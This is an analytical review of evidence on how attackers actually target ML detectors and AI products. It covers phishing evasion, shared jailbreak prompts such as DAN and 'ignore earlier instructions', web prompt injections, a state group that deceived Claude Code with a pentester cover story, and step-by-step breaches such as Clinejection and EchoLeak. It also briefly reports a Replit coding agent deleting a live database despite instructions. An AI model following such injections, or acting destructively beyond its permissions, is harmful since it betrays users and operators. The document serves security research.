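The paper's conclusion depends partly on the familiar argument that attackers who can succeed with little money or effort won't spend more. The 100 pages can't confirm this on their own because of how they were selected.

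The sample contained only pages with uncertain scores. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently scored as legitimate and let through without an analyst seeing it, so it could not have been among the 9,174. An attacker using a good gradient-based method would aim for this result, since the attacker's program can keep altering the page until its phishing score is very low. The sample was therefore most likely to leave out the most successful computed attacks. It would also have left out the most successful handmade ones, so nobody can tell from it which kind was more common among the pages that got through.

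The inspection had a similar weakness. The researchers judged screenshots by eye, and a computed change can be too faint to see, so a page altered this way would have looked like an ordinary copy of a login page. Its uncertain score might have made them suspicious, but they had no test that could identify the cause. They suggest that digital forensics might eventually provide one.

The study found no obvious computed attacks among the 4,600 pages, which is still reasonable evidence that such attacks were not common against this detector in July 2022. Transfer attacks often work only partly, and a partial success could easily receive an uncertain score. If phishers had been using computed attacks on a large scale, some clumsy examples would probably have turned up. The study is much weaker evidence about whether a few skilled attackers used them.

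### Half a million real pages

Ji and colleagues avoided part of this selection problem by starting with known phishing pages and checking which ones the detectors missed. They counted every miss equally, whether the detector was confidently wrong or only narrowly wrong.

The researchers obtained 15.7 million phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software reached 6.1 million of the pages before those pages went offline. After removing error pages and limiting near-identical ones, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They gave seven detectors the same information about brands, then ran six of them on the full collection. The seventh was slow and expensive, so they tested it on a smaller sample.

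The detectors did worse than their designers had reported. Phishpedia caught 88 per cent of pages imitating brands on its logo list when that list was up to date, but only 70 per cent of the full collection. It also flagged 16 per cent of a set of legitimate pages. PhishIntention flagged none of those, but caught only 53 per cent of the phishing pages. Many phishers could therefore get past one of these detectors simply by imitating a brand that was not on its list.

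To find out why pages got through, the researchers inspected 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. The causes were clearest for the four detectors that rely on logos. Visible differences accounted for 76 per cent of the misses for Involution, 74 per cent for Phishpedia, 56 per cent for PhishIntention and 35 per cent for PhishZoo, an older system. Of the 1,000 missed pages sampled for Phishpedia, 194 had an outdated logo, 157 had a changed logo background and 88 had no logo. An outdated logo may not be a deliberate tactic, since the phisher could have copied an old version of the site.

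These figures broadly support the earlier study's account of simple changes. The remaining pages, which made up between 24 and 65 per cent of the misses depending on the detector, fit that account less well. Their logos looked much like the real ones, so a faint computed change would fall into this group. On some of these pages the detector analysed the wrong part of the screen, and on others it found the right logo but scored it below the cut-off. Ji and colleagues write that this could indicate adversarial manipulation, with phishers adjusting their logos to stay just under the cut-off.

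Many of these cases have simpler explanations. Any slightly imperfect copy of a logo loses some similarity, so a page can score below the cut-off without the phisher calculating anything. Most of the Phishpedia scores in this group fell between 0.6 and 0.83, a wide range if phishers were aiming just below 0.83. Phishers also had little reason to tune their pages against academic detectors that few of their victims used. And the logo often doesn't seem to be why PhishIntention missed a page. It located the right logo on 377 of the pages it missed, but the researchers set 349 of those aside because they had failed other checks, such as the one for a login form. A phisher can avoid that check by showing a QR code instead of a form.

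Neither study identified a phishing page that someone made with gradients. But the newer study leaves a sizeable group of missed phishing pages without a clear cause, and investigators would have to search that group for any made with gradients.

### Do evasive pages still fool people?

A phishing page that gets past the software still has to fool a person. This could in principle be a reason for phishers to compute faint pixel changes that evade the detector, because these leave the logo looking normal, while a blurred or missing logo might put victims off.

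Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, compared how people rate ordinary phishing pages and pages that evade detectors. They recruited 470 people in the United States and split them equally between two studies. Each person rated 15 screenshots, seven of which showed genuine pages. In the first study, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. In the second, four came from the security company's collection of 100, and the researchers made the other four to get past a detector they had trained.

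Participants recognised 51 per cent of the ordinary phishing pages and 63 per cent of the real evasive ones. The difference was statistically significant, so the evasive pages seem to have been less convincing. Participants still missed 37 per cent of them, although the researchers had told them in advance that the study was about phishing. People who come across such a page while checking their email would probably do worse.

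The evasion tactics may not explain the whole difference. The two studies used different pages, so nobody saw the same page with and without a blurred logo, and the ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018. When participants explained their answers about the real evasive pages, they mentioned text in 22 per cent of the usable responses, layout in 18 per cent and the logo in only 9 per cent. Some of the pages may have looked suspicious for reasons unrelated to evading a detector.

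The pages that the researchers made themselves show the effects of individual changes more clearly. Participants caught 85 per cent of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50 per cent of those with a new background image, 53 per cent of those with extra images at the bottom and 56 per cent of those that displayed the password as the user typed it. None of the last three rates differed significantly from the rate for ordinary phishing pages. Replacing the whole background is a large, visible change, yet it got past the researchers' detector without making people more suspicious. A phisher who can do this has less reason to compute an invisible change.

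Yuan and colleagues report that *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) showed people 18 pages that had got past one component of a real detector, without telling them the exercise was about phishing. Not telling them is closer to ordinary browsing, though Yuan's team warns that it can make the answers less reliable. The study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it can't show whether people are less likely to fall for pages that evade detection.

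### How the finding changed in the retelling

Later writers have overstated the phishers' success with the 100 pages. Yuan and colleagues write that the pages "bypassed" a commercial detector, and that the detector had more than 9,000 false negatives (phishing pages classified as safe) in one month. But the detector had given those 9,174 pages uncertain scores and referred them to human analysts. Most of those that the researchers inspected also showed no sign of evasion.

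Microsoft's red team made a similar change when it used the study to support its lesson on gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the phishing pages as successful evasions and extend the paper's title, writing that real attackers don't compute gradients, "they prompt engineer". The phishing study doesn't support the added claim about prompt engineering, though the team's own operations give it some support.

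The Decoder's *Microsoft tested 100 AI tools and found hackers don't need complex math* then attributes the added line about prompt engineering to the study itself, which it calls "one study cited in Microsoft's report". The phishers in that study faced image classifiers, which don't take instructions, and their pages date from four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reader of the article would reasonably but wrongly conclude that researchers had watched criminals write prompts.

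## What do people who attack language models in the wild actually do?

Someone who attacks a language model can write to it in plain words, whereas a phisher trying to get past an image classifier can only change how his page looks. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were sharing prompts that made it break its rules.

### Jailbreaks that people shared online

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag, and checked the prompts from Reddit and Discord by hand.

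Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the posters were amateurs, because 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, targeting newer models as they came out. Under many of the posts, users discussed whether the prompt worked. These users optimised their prompts through trial, discussion and rewriting.

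The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into types by measuring how many characters they would have to change to turn one prompt into another, then grouping the close matches. This gave 131 groups, of which 11 had at least nine members. The oldest and most widespread of these told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Prompts in a more elaborate group told the model to ignore earlier instructions, claimed to switch on a "developer mode", and ordered it to make up an answer if it didn't know one. Other groups asked for two replies, with the second from a character who contradicts the first, or placed the request inside a fictional world. The average jailbreak was about one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt, though longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful.

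Small groups of prompts circulated for 42 days on average and large ones for 208. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt prompts that work, and that the ones that fail soon disappear.

They tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on six models. GPT-4 wrote 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and the researchers asked each question five times with each prompt. They ran the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with these success rates:

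| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions covered topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model usually discussed anyway. The March version answered only 5 per cent of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, but 52 per cent with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

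The November version refused even to add one and one when the prompt included a jailbreak that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed filter for known jailbreaks. They then used a program to put typing errors in the prompts at random, rather than using gradients to calculate which characters to change. With errors in 10 per cent of the words, the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks rose from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent.

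These results come from putting the researchers' own questions to models from 2023, so they don't show what the posters wanted from ChatGPT or whether anyone came to harm. The collection also leaves out prompts that people kept private. Some Discord users asked others not to share jailbreaks on public platforms, where OpenAI might notice them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord. Anyone who had computed a working jailbreak would have had the same reason to keep it private.

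Researchers who recruit participants can watch them work, including when they fail. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise create jailbreaks. Public challenges are much larger, but entrants have little to lose if an attempt fails, so their choice of method is weak evidence of what a criminal would choose.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can also look for indirect prompt injections on public web pages.

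In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches and removed tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

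Few of the injections were original. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 per cent of them, and the most common, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction to return random numbers.

In the Common Crawl data, website operators had planted 81 per cent of the injections on their own sites. Another 18 per cent were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 2 per cent were in comments and similar posts.

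Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also counted injections by aim in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), using the company's own monitoring data. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Aim of the injection | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense or irrelevant text | 55% | 28.6% |
| Keep AI systems from using the content | 27% | 8.1% |
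| Expose visitors that are AI programs | 20% | No separate figure |
| Promote a site, product or person | 10% | 8.1% (search manipulation only) |
| Run destructive or other system commands | 1% | 14.2% |
| Make an AI agent spend money | No separate figure | 6.2% |
| Get harmful content past an AI moderator | No separate figure | 9.5% in the text, 5.5% in the chart |
| Steal data | 0.1% | No separate figure |

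Khodayari and colleagues' percentages add up to more than 100 because one injection could have several aims. Unit 42 doesn't report how many cases its percentages are based on.

Khodayari and colleagues class nonsense output, the largest category, as an attack, but at least 1,593 of the 2,042 sites in their data carried both nonsense prompts and prompts meant to protect content. Many site owners probably used the nonsense prompts to protect their content, since someone who copies personal profiles has nothing to sell if their model returns random numbers. These site owners are using prompt injection against AI companies and data collectors, and few security teams would count the result as a breach.

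Other nonsense prompts are jokes. Unit 42 found an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives an example from Google's research, an instruction for AI agents to "Tweet like a bird". Neither count lists pranks separately, so their share is unknown.

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes how Google's threat intelligence teams scanned several editions of Common Crawl. They searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away, but Google doesn't report how common each type was. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, grew by 32 per cent between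 November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

### Attempts at theft and fraud

Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections meant to extract data, nine aimed at the system prompt and four at other secrets. Google also found only a small number, including one from a website author who was evidently experimenting. In 2025, security researchers published sophisticated, working methods of stealing data through prompt injection, but Google saw no significant use of them on the pages it scanned.

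Attempts to get money are easier to find. Unit 42 describes one page with instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another with instructions to buy a pair of running shoes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a more careful scheme found by the security company Zscaler. The attackers built a fake documentation page for a Python software library and pushed it up the search rankings so that coding agents would find it. The page contained hidden text claiming that the agent could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with instructions for paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The attackers also used the site to try to cheat human programmers. The scheme needed a plausible story, a small price and some knowledge of search engines, all of which online fraudsters had long before AI agents existed.

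The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection advertises "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The attackers planted 24 injections in the page to get an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Some were in text too small to see or the same colour as the background. Others were split across several parts of the page, encoded, or translated into other languages. The attackers also labelled the methods in the page's code. They were searching for a method that works, but this kind of search needs no gradient and no access to the target model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a real advertisement checker.

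Some of the alarming categories may exaggerate the danger. Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if an AI system obeyed it, so a hidden instruction to delete a database counts as critical. The attack would work only if the AI system had access to a database, had permission to delete it and followed instructions from an untrusted source. Google found similar commands to erase a user's files and thought they were unlikely to succeed. It attributes most of what it found to individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

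### How often does the planted text work?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent.

Across all the models, injections succeeded in 3.9 per cent of trials when the page was supplied as plain text and 1.1 per cent when its full code was supplied. Many of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. The code shows that this text is hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the injection looks like part of the article. Small models did worst, following the injection in 8 per cent of the plain-text trials. In six trials a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

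These rates don't measure the danger to a working AI agent, because the models only had to write a summary and had no tools to misuse. A real agent might have more power to cause harm but also more protection. Some pages were also too long for the smaller models, which then failed to produce a usable answer. A success rate of 1.6 per cent would be poor for someone trying to hijack a particular agent, but it may be enough for a site owner who plants one line of text and leaves it there for years. Of the injected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection then.

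### Would a survey notice a computed injection?

None of these surveys reports an injection computed with gradients. In Unit 42's data, 85.2 per cent of the injections relied on what it calls social engineering, such as claiming special authority, posing as a security update or presenting the request as a test. Another 7 per cent used punctuation from computer code to make the injected text look like part of the program's own data. The 1.8 per cent that Unit 42 classed as garbled text were still readable commands, partly disguised by broken phrases and odd punctuation.

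This evidence is weaker than it seems because Google and Khodayari's team both searched for familiar English phrases. Computed gibberish contains no such phrases, so neither search would have found it unless it appeared next to an ordinary command. Khodayari's team considered a method based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. That method would have been more likely to detect gibberish, but running it on more than a billion pages would have cost too much. Their searches would also have missed injections in most other languages and in images.

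Some attackers could avoid these surveys. A website can recognise a particular AI agent and show the injection only to that agent, so an archive of the web would hold a harmless copy of the page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A skilled attacker with one valuable target would have good reason to use such places, and is also the most likely to find a computed string worth the effort. The surveys therefore provide good evidence about common, careless injections but little about rare, careful ones.

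### Links in emails

Over 60 days, Microsoft's Defender security researchers (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email, where the attacker can choose the recipient. They found 50 different prompts that tried to change what an assistant remembers about its user.

Most major AI assistants accept web links that contain a ready-made prompt. A company puts such a link behind a button marked "Summarize with AI", usually on its website and sometimes in an email. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant opens with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations. A reader who asks about accounting software weeks later would have no reason to connect the answer with the button.

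The 50 prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and, in one case, computer security. Microsoft says all of them were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. They didn't need to know how to write a prompt, because free software generates the buttons. Its makers advertise it as a way to get more recommendations from AI assistants.

But Microsoft was counting prompts with a promotional purpose, so the senders were businesses, as you'd expect. The figure also leaves out instructions that a stranger hides in the body of an email, and how often people try that is unknown. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 prompts worked, only that the results varied between assistants and over time.

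### A state-backed group with a cover story

Lack of skill may explain why businesses and pranksters use simple methods, but it is a less convincing explanation for a government-backed hacking group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a group. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, calls the group GTG-1002 and noticed its activity in mid-September 2025.

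According to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that summarised the case, Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial tool for programmers, which can write software, run it and act on the results. Claude's safety training should have made it refuse to break into other people's computers, but the attackers got round this by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences.

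The story was well chosen because security firms do break into computer networks with the owners' permission, and a tester may run exactly the same commands as a spy. The difference is a contract that the model has no access to. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest testers, so it has to rely partly on what the user says. NVIDIA's red team exploited the same weakness by telling agents that its members were administrators.

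Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human help. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed the accounts and added measures to detect similar attacks.

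In this case the attackers used the AI product as a tool to break into other organisations, so the intrusions were not breaches of AI products and don't show how such products fail when someone attacks them from outside. They do show how a government-backed group got around a model's safety training. Although the group could presumably have afforded specialists and computing time, it told the model a lie in ordinary language, which worked well enough for the campaign to go ahead.

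One case can't show what such groups usually do. The report's entry in Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malicious software, also lists Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse and tags it with the labels of 37 groups or operations. Malpedia doesn't record how each of them got Claude to help.

A company's threat reports also cover only the misuse that its staff notice on its own service. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, for example, can't watch someone who runs another developer's model on their own computer. If that person computed an attack string there, Anthropic could notice it only when they tried it on Claude.

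## How have AI products been breached?

The state-backed group in Anthropic's report used an AI product to break into other organisations. When the AI product is itself the target, news reports use "breach" both for thefts by criminals and for flaws that researchers found and reported. Nine main cases from 2025 and 2026 show the different ways to break into AI products. Intruders carried out six, and researchers demonstrated the other three.

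### A forgotten test account

Many McDonald's franchisees in the United States screen job applicants with a chatbot named Olivia on a website called McHire. In late June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got through the administrators' login page by trying "123456" as both the username and the password. According to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025), the login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019.

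McHire's second flaw was that an internal interface returned any application a user requested by number, without checking whether the user had permission to see it. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* (2025) describes how Carroll and Curry submitted a test application, changed its number slightly and saw other people's data, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. They could also read applicants' conversations with Olivia without having to trick the chatbot.

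Sources differ on what the widely quoted figure of 64 million counts. Krebs on Security (2025) applies it to records and ThaiCERT to applications, while AI Incident Database's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) refers to as many as 64 million job seekers. One person can apply for several jobs, so the number of people may be smaller. The figure also measures how much data the researchers could have reached, not how much anyone stole. They reported the flaw to McDonald's and to Paradox.ai, the company behind the chatbot, which has since addressed it, according to *McDonald’s AI recruiting tool had a super-sized security flaw*. The episode was a demonstration by these researchers, although Claremont's case study calls it a data breach.

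Other AI companies have left data open without a password. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz took minutes to find a public database linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* reports that the database held more than a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys, and that DeepSeek promptly secured it.

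Researchers made similar discoveries at two smaller services in 2026. 302.ai, which resells access to many companies' models, had left 17.6 million files in an open storage folder, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports no evidence that criminals copied them. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that a badly configured database behind the phone app Chat & Ask AI gave a researcher access to about 300 million messages. Any company that stores customer data can make these mistakes, but chat logs are unusually revealing because people tell chatbots things they would not put in a web form.

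### Stolen keys to other companies' data

Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. They can connect it to other business software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without asking for a password each time.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. It found no flaw in Salesforce itself, since the intruders used valid tokens.

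On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft did not indicate in the announcement that anyone had already stolen the tokens. Google warned of the theft on 26 August.

This was a confirmed breach with many victims, and the chatbot's model played no part in it. A marketing tool without AI could have held the same tokens and exposed the same records. The theft therefore counts as an AI breach only if the term covers everything that happens to an AI product, rather than only what happens because of the AI. Several of the largest cases qualify only under the broader definition, so including them makes conventional bugs look more important.

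Attackers breached Fireworks AI in a similar way in November 2026. The company runs open models on its servers for other companies, including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that the attackers got into Fireworks AI's cloud provider and from there into its development system, then took chat transcripts, payment information and some datasets. Fireworks AI attributed the incident to misuse of internal credentials and believes the attackers wanted money, perhaps from reselling access to language models.

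### A flaw that Langflow had already fixed

Langflow is a free program for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. Versions before 1.3.0 had a function that checked Python code submitted by users. It did not require them to log in, and it ran parts of the code while checking it.

Python can run some parts of a function definition as soon as it reads them, before anyone calls the function. Attackers put their commands in those parts. Trend Micro, a security company, explains that Langflow did not screen the code or isolate it from the rest of the server, so the commands ran with the server's privileges.

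The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-3248, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Langflow's developers fixed it in March 2025. On 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In June, The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025) reported Trend Micro's finding that attackers were using published demonstration code to break into servers and install Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a network of hijacked computers. CISA classifies the attack as one that can be automated in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE* (2025).

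The victims were running old versions of the program, and updating would have fixed the vulnerability. The attackers didn't have to discover anything, since researchers had already published working exploit code. They also didn't need a language model to write or run anything for them. The attack involved only ordinary server software that people used for building AI.

### Two tampered coding assistants

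In 2026, attackers tampered with Cline, a coding assistant. The attack probably began with a prompt. Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". They had set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort new issues.

In Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan sets out how an outsider could exploit this agent:

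1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in the title. The system copies the title into the agent's prompt, and the agent follows the instructions.
2. The agent has broad privileges, so the attacker can use it to plant files in a cache, a store of saved files that Cline's other automated jobs also use.
3. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the planted files, which lets the attacker steal its publishing tokens.
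4. The tokens for the test version have the same rights as those for the main version, so the attacker can publish a tampered release to all users.

The first step is an indirect prompt injection, and the later steps exploit excessive permissions and poor separation between jobs. A person can write the injected text by hand. Without the other weaknesses, the injection would have affected only how bug reports were sorted.

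The weakness existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Khan tested the method on a copy of Cline's code and tried to warn the developers. After they ignored his last email, he published his findings on 9 February, and they fixed the problem about half an hour later. By then, someone else had already found the weakness. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) shows that an account with a name resembling GitHub's automation had opened and closed several test issues by 31 January.

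On 17 February, an intruder used a stolen token to publish a tampered version of Cline. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent. The maintainers marked the version as unsafe about eight hours later. The February repair had closed the way in, but at least one token still worked eight days after that repair.

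The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher who considered the damage low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start it. Nobody has established who the intruder was or what they wanted. The link to Khan's method is only probable. Socket, a security company, calls the cache poisoning "suspected" in a report listed in the AI Incident Database.

In the attack on Amazon Q, another coding assistant, the intruder got in through a conventional security flaw and used a prompt to try to do the damage. In July 2025, the intruder exploited a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the assistant's public source, and an automated process included that code in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) says the planted instructions were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The intruder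 did breach Amazon's release process, but users were probably spared because the instructions failed. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, attributed the failure to a syntax error, replaced the token and released a clean version.

### A support bot with the power to change passwords

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems for Instagram users. Hackers found that it would give them other people's accounts.

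The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes the steps. The hacker first used a virtual private network to appear to be near the account's owner and avoid Instagram's automatic checks. He then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, the hacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared. The assistant never checked that he owned the account, since the code proved only that he could read his own email.

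Members of Telegram channels shared the method and offered the stolen usernames for sale. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that very short usernames can sell for six-figure sums. The hackers took over the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Obama White House, and posted AI-generated pictures on the latter. Meta later told the state of Maine that hackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts (Roth, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*).

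Sources disagree about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack and whether Meta's fix worked. The Decoder says the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that many users add to their passwords, but the security company Bitdefender says it reportedly prevented many takeovers. The day after Meta announced a fix, more users reported losing their accounts and hackers claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

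Meta blamed a bug. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers just asked for something the assistant had the power to do. A web form that let anyone attach an email address to any account would have the same flaw. Still, the hackers reached the account system only through a short written request to a chatbot, which cost them almost nothing. This is probably the clearest case of criminals using manually written text to take something valuable from an AI product's users.

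### An email that Copilot obeyed

Researchers at Aim Security found a more intricate attack, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the AI. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with other company material. The instructions lead it to collect private data from that material and put it in a web request that the attacker can observe. The employee doesn't have to click on anything in the email. The data leaves by a route similar to the one that NVIDIA's red team kept finding in other products.

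Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the attack, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack worked on a real product, but nobody has documented a victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, therefore classifies it as demonstrated and not as a case of actual harm.

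### Which weakness came first?

The table sorts the cases by the weakness the attacker used first. "Both" means the attack began with a prompt and also depended on a conventional bug.

| First weakness | Case | What it exposed or changed | Breach or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bug | McHire, June 2025 | Up to 64 million job applications | Demonstration |
| Conventional bug | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Chats and secret keys | Demonstration |
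| Conventional bug | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records, with more than 700 organisations possibly affected | Breach |
| Conventional bug | Langflow, 2025 | Control of unpatched servers | Breach |
| Conventional bug | Amazon Q, July 2025 | A release containing a destructive prompt that failed | Breach |
| Conventional bug | Fireworks AI, November 2026 | Chat transcripts and payment information | Breach |
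| Handcrafted prompt | Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Probably 20,225 Instagram accounts | Breach |
| Both | Cline, February 2026 | A release that installed unwanted software | Breach |
| Both | EchoLeak, 2025 | A company's private data in Copilot | Demonstration |
| Computed attack | None | | |

Some of these labels are debatable. Someone who agrees with Willison could move Meta's assistant to the first group. Salesloft and Fireworks AI have not explained how the intruders first got in, and stolen credentials can come from a software flaw or a deceived employee.

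The cases also can't show how common each kind is, because they were chosen to cover different ways of getting in. Estimating proportions would require sources that collect cases systematically.

### What the databases count

The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most people would not call many of these security failures. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, used 1,130 of the incidents and noted that they include discrimination and misinformation. It could link only 320 of them to the 47 AI companies it studied. A percentage of all 1,366 incidents would therefore be weak evidence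 of how attackers get into products.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques run by a US non-profit, focuses on security but is much smaller. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 attacks in it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the catalogue as drawing on both real cases and red-team demonstrations, so not all 26 were breaches.

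Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and researchers' blogs, and merged duplicate reports to get 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. They required each record to have a working source and a supporting quotation. They count harm as real only if an actual person or organisation suffered a consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
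|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosed vulnerability or research demonstration | 285 | 5 |

More than half of the 487 records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, almost none of which harmed anyone. Nearly half of the harmful events had no attacker. In one, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Citing all the records as evidence of attacks on AI would badly mislead readers.

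The registry's figures also depend heavily on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues examined 336 records in which a generative AI system took the harmful action itself, and 81 of them involved real harm. One website, Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the records, all of them demonstrations and none of which involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed these, the share of records with real harm rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

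Each event or campaign gets one record, so an attack on 700 organisations would count the same as a flaw that a researcher demonstrated once. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't be used to estimate how often AI agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many failures go unreported.

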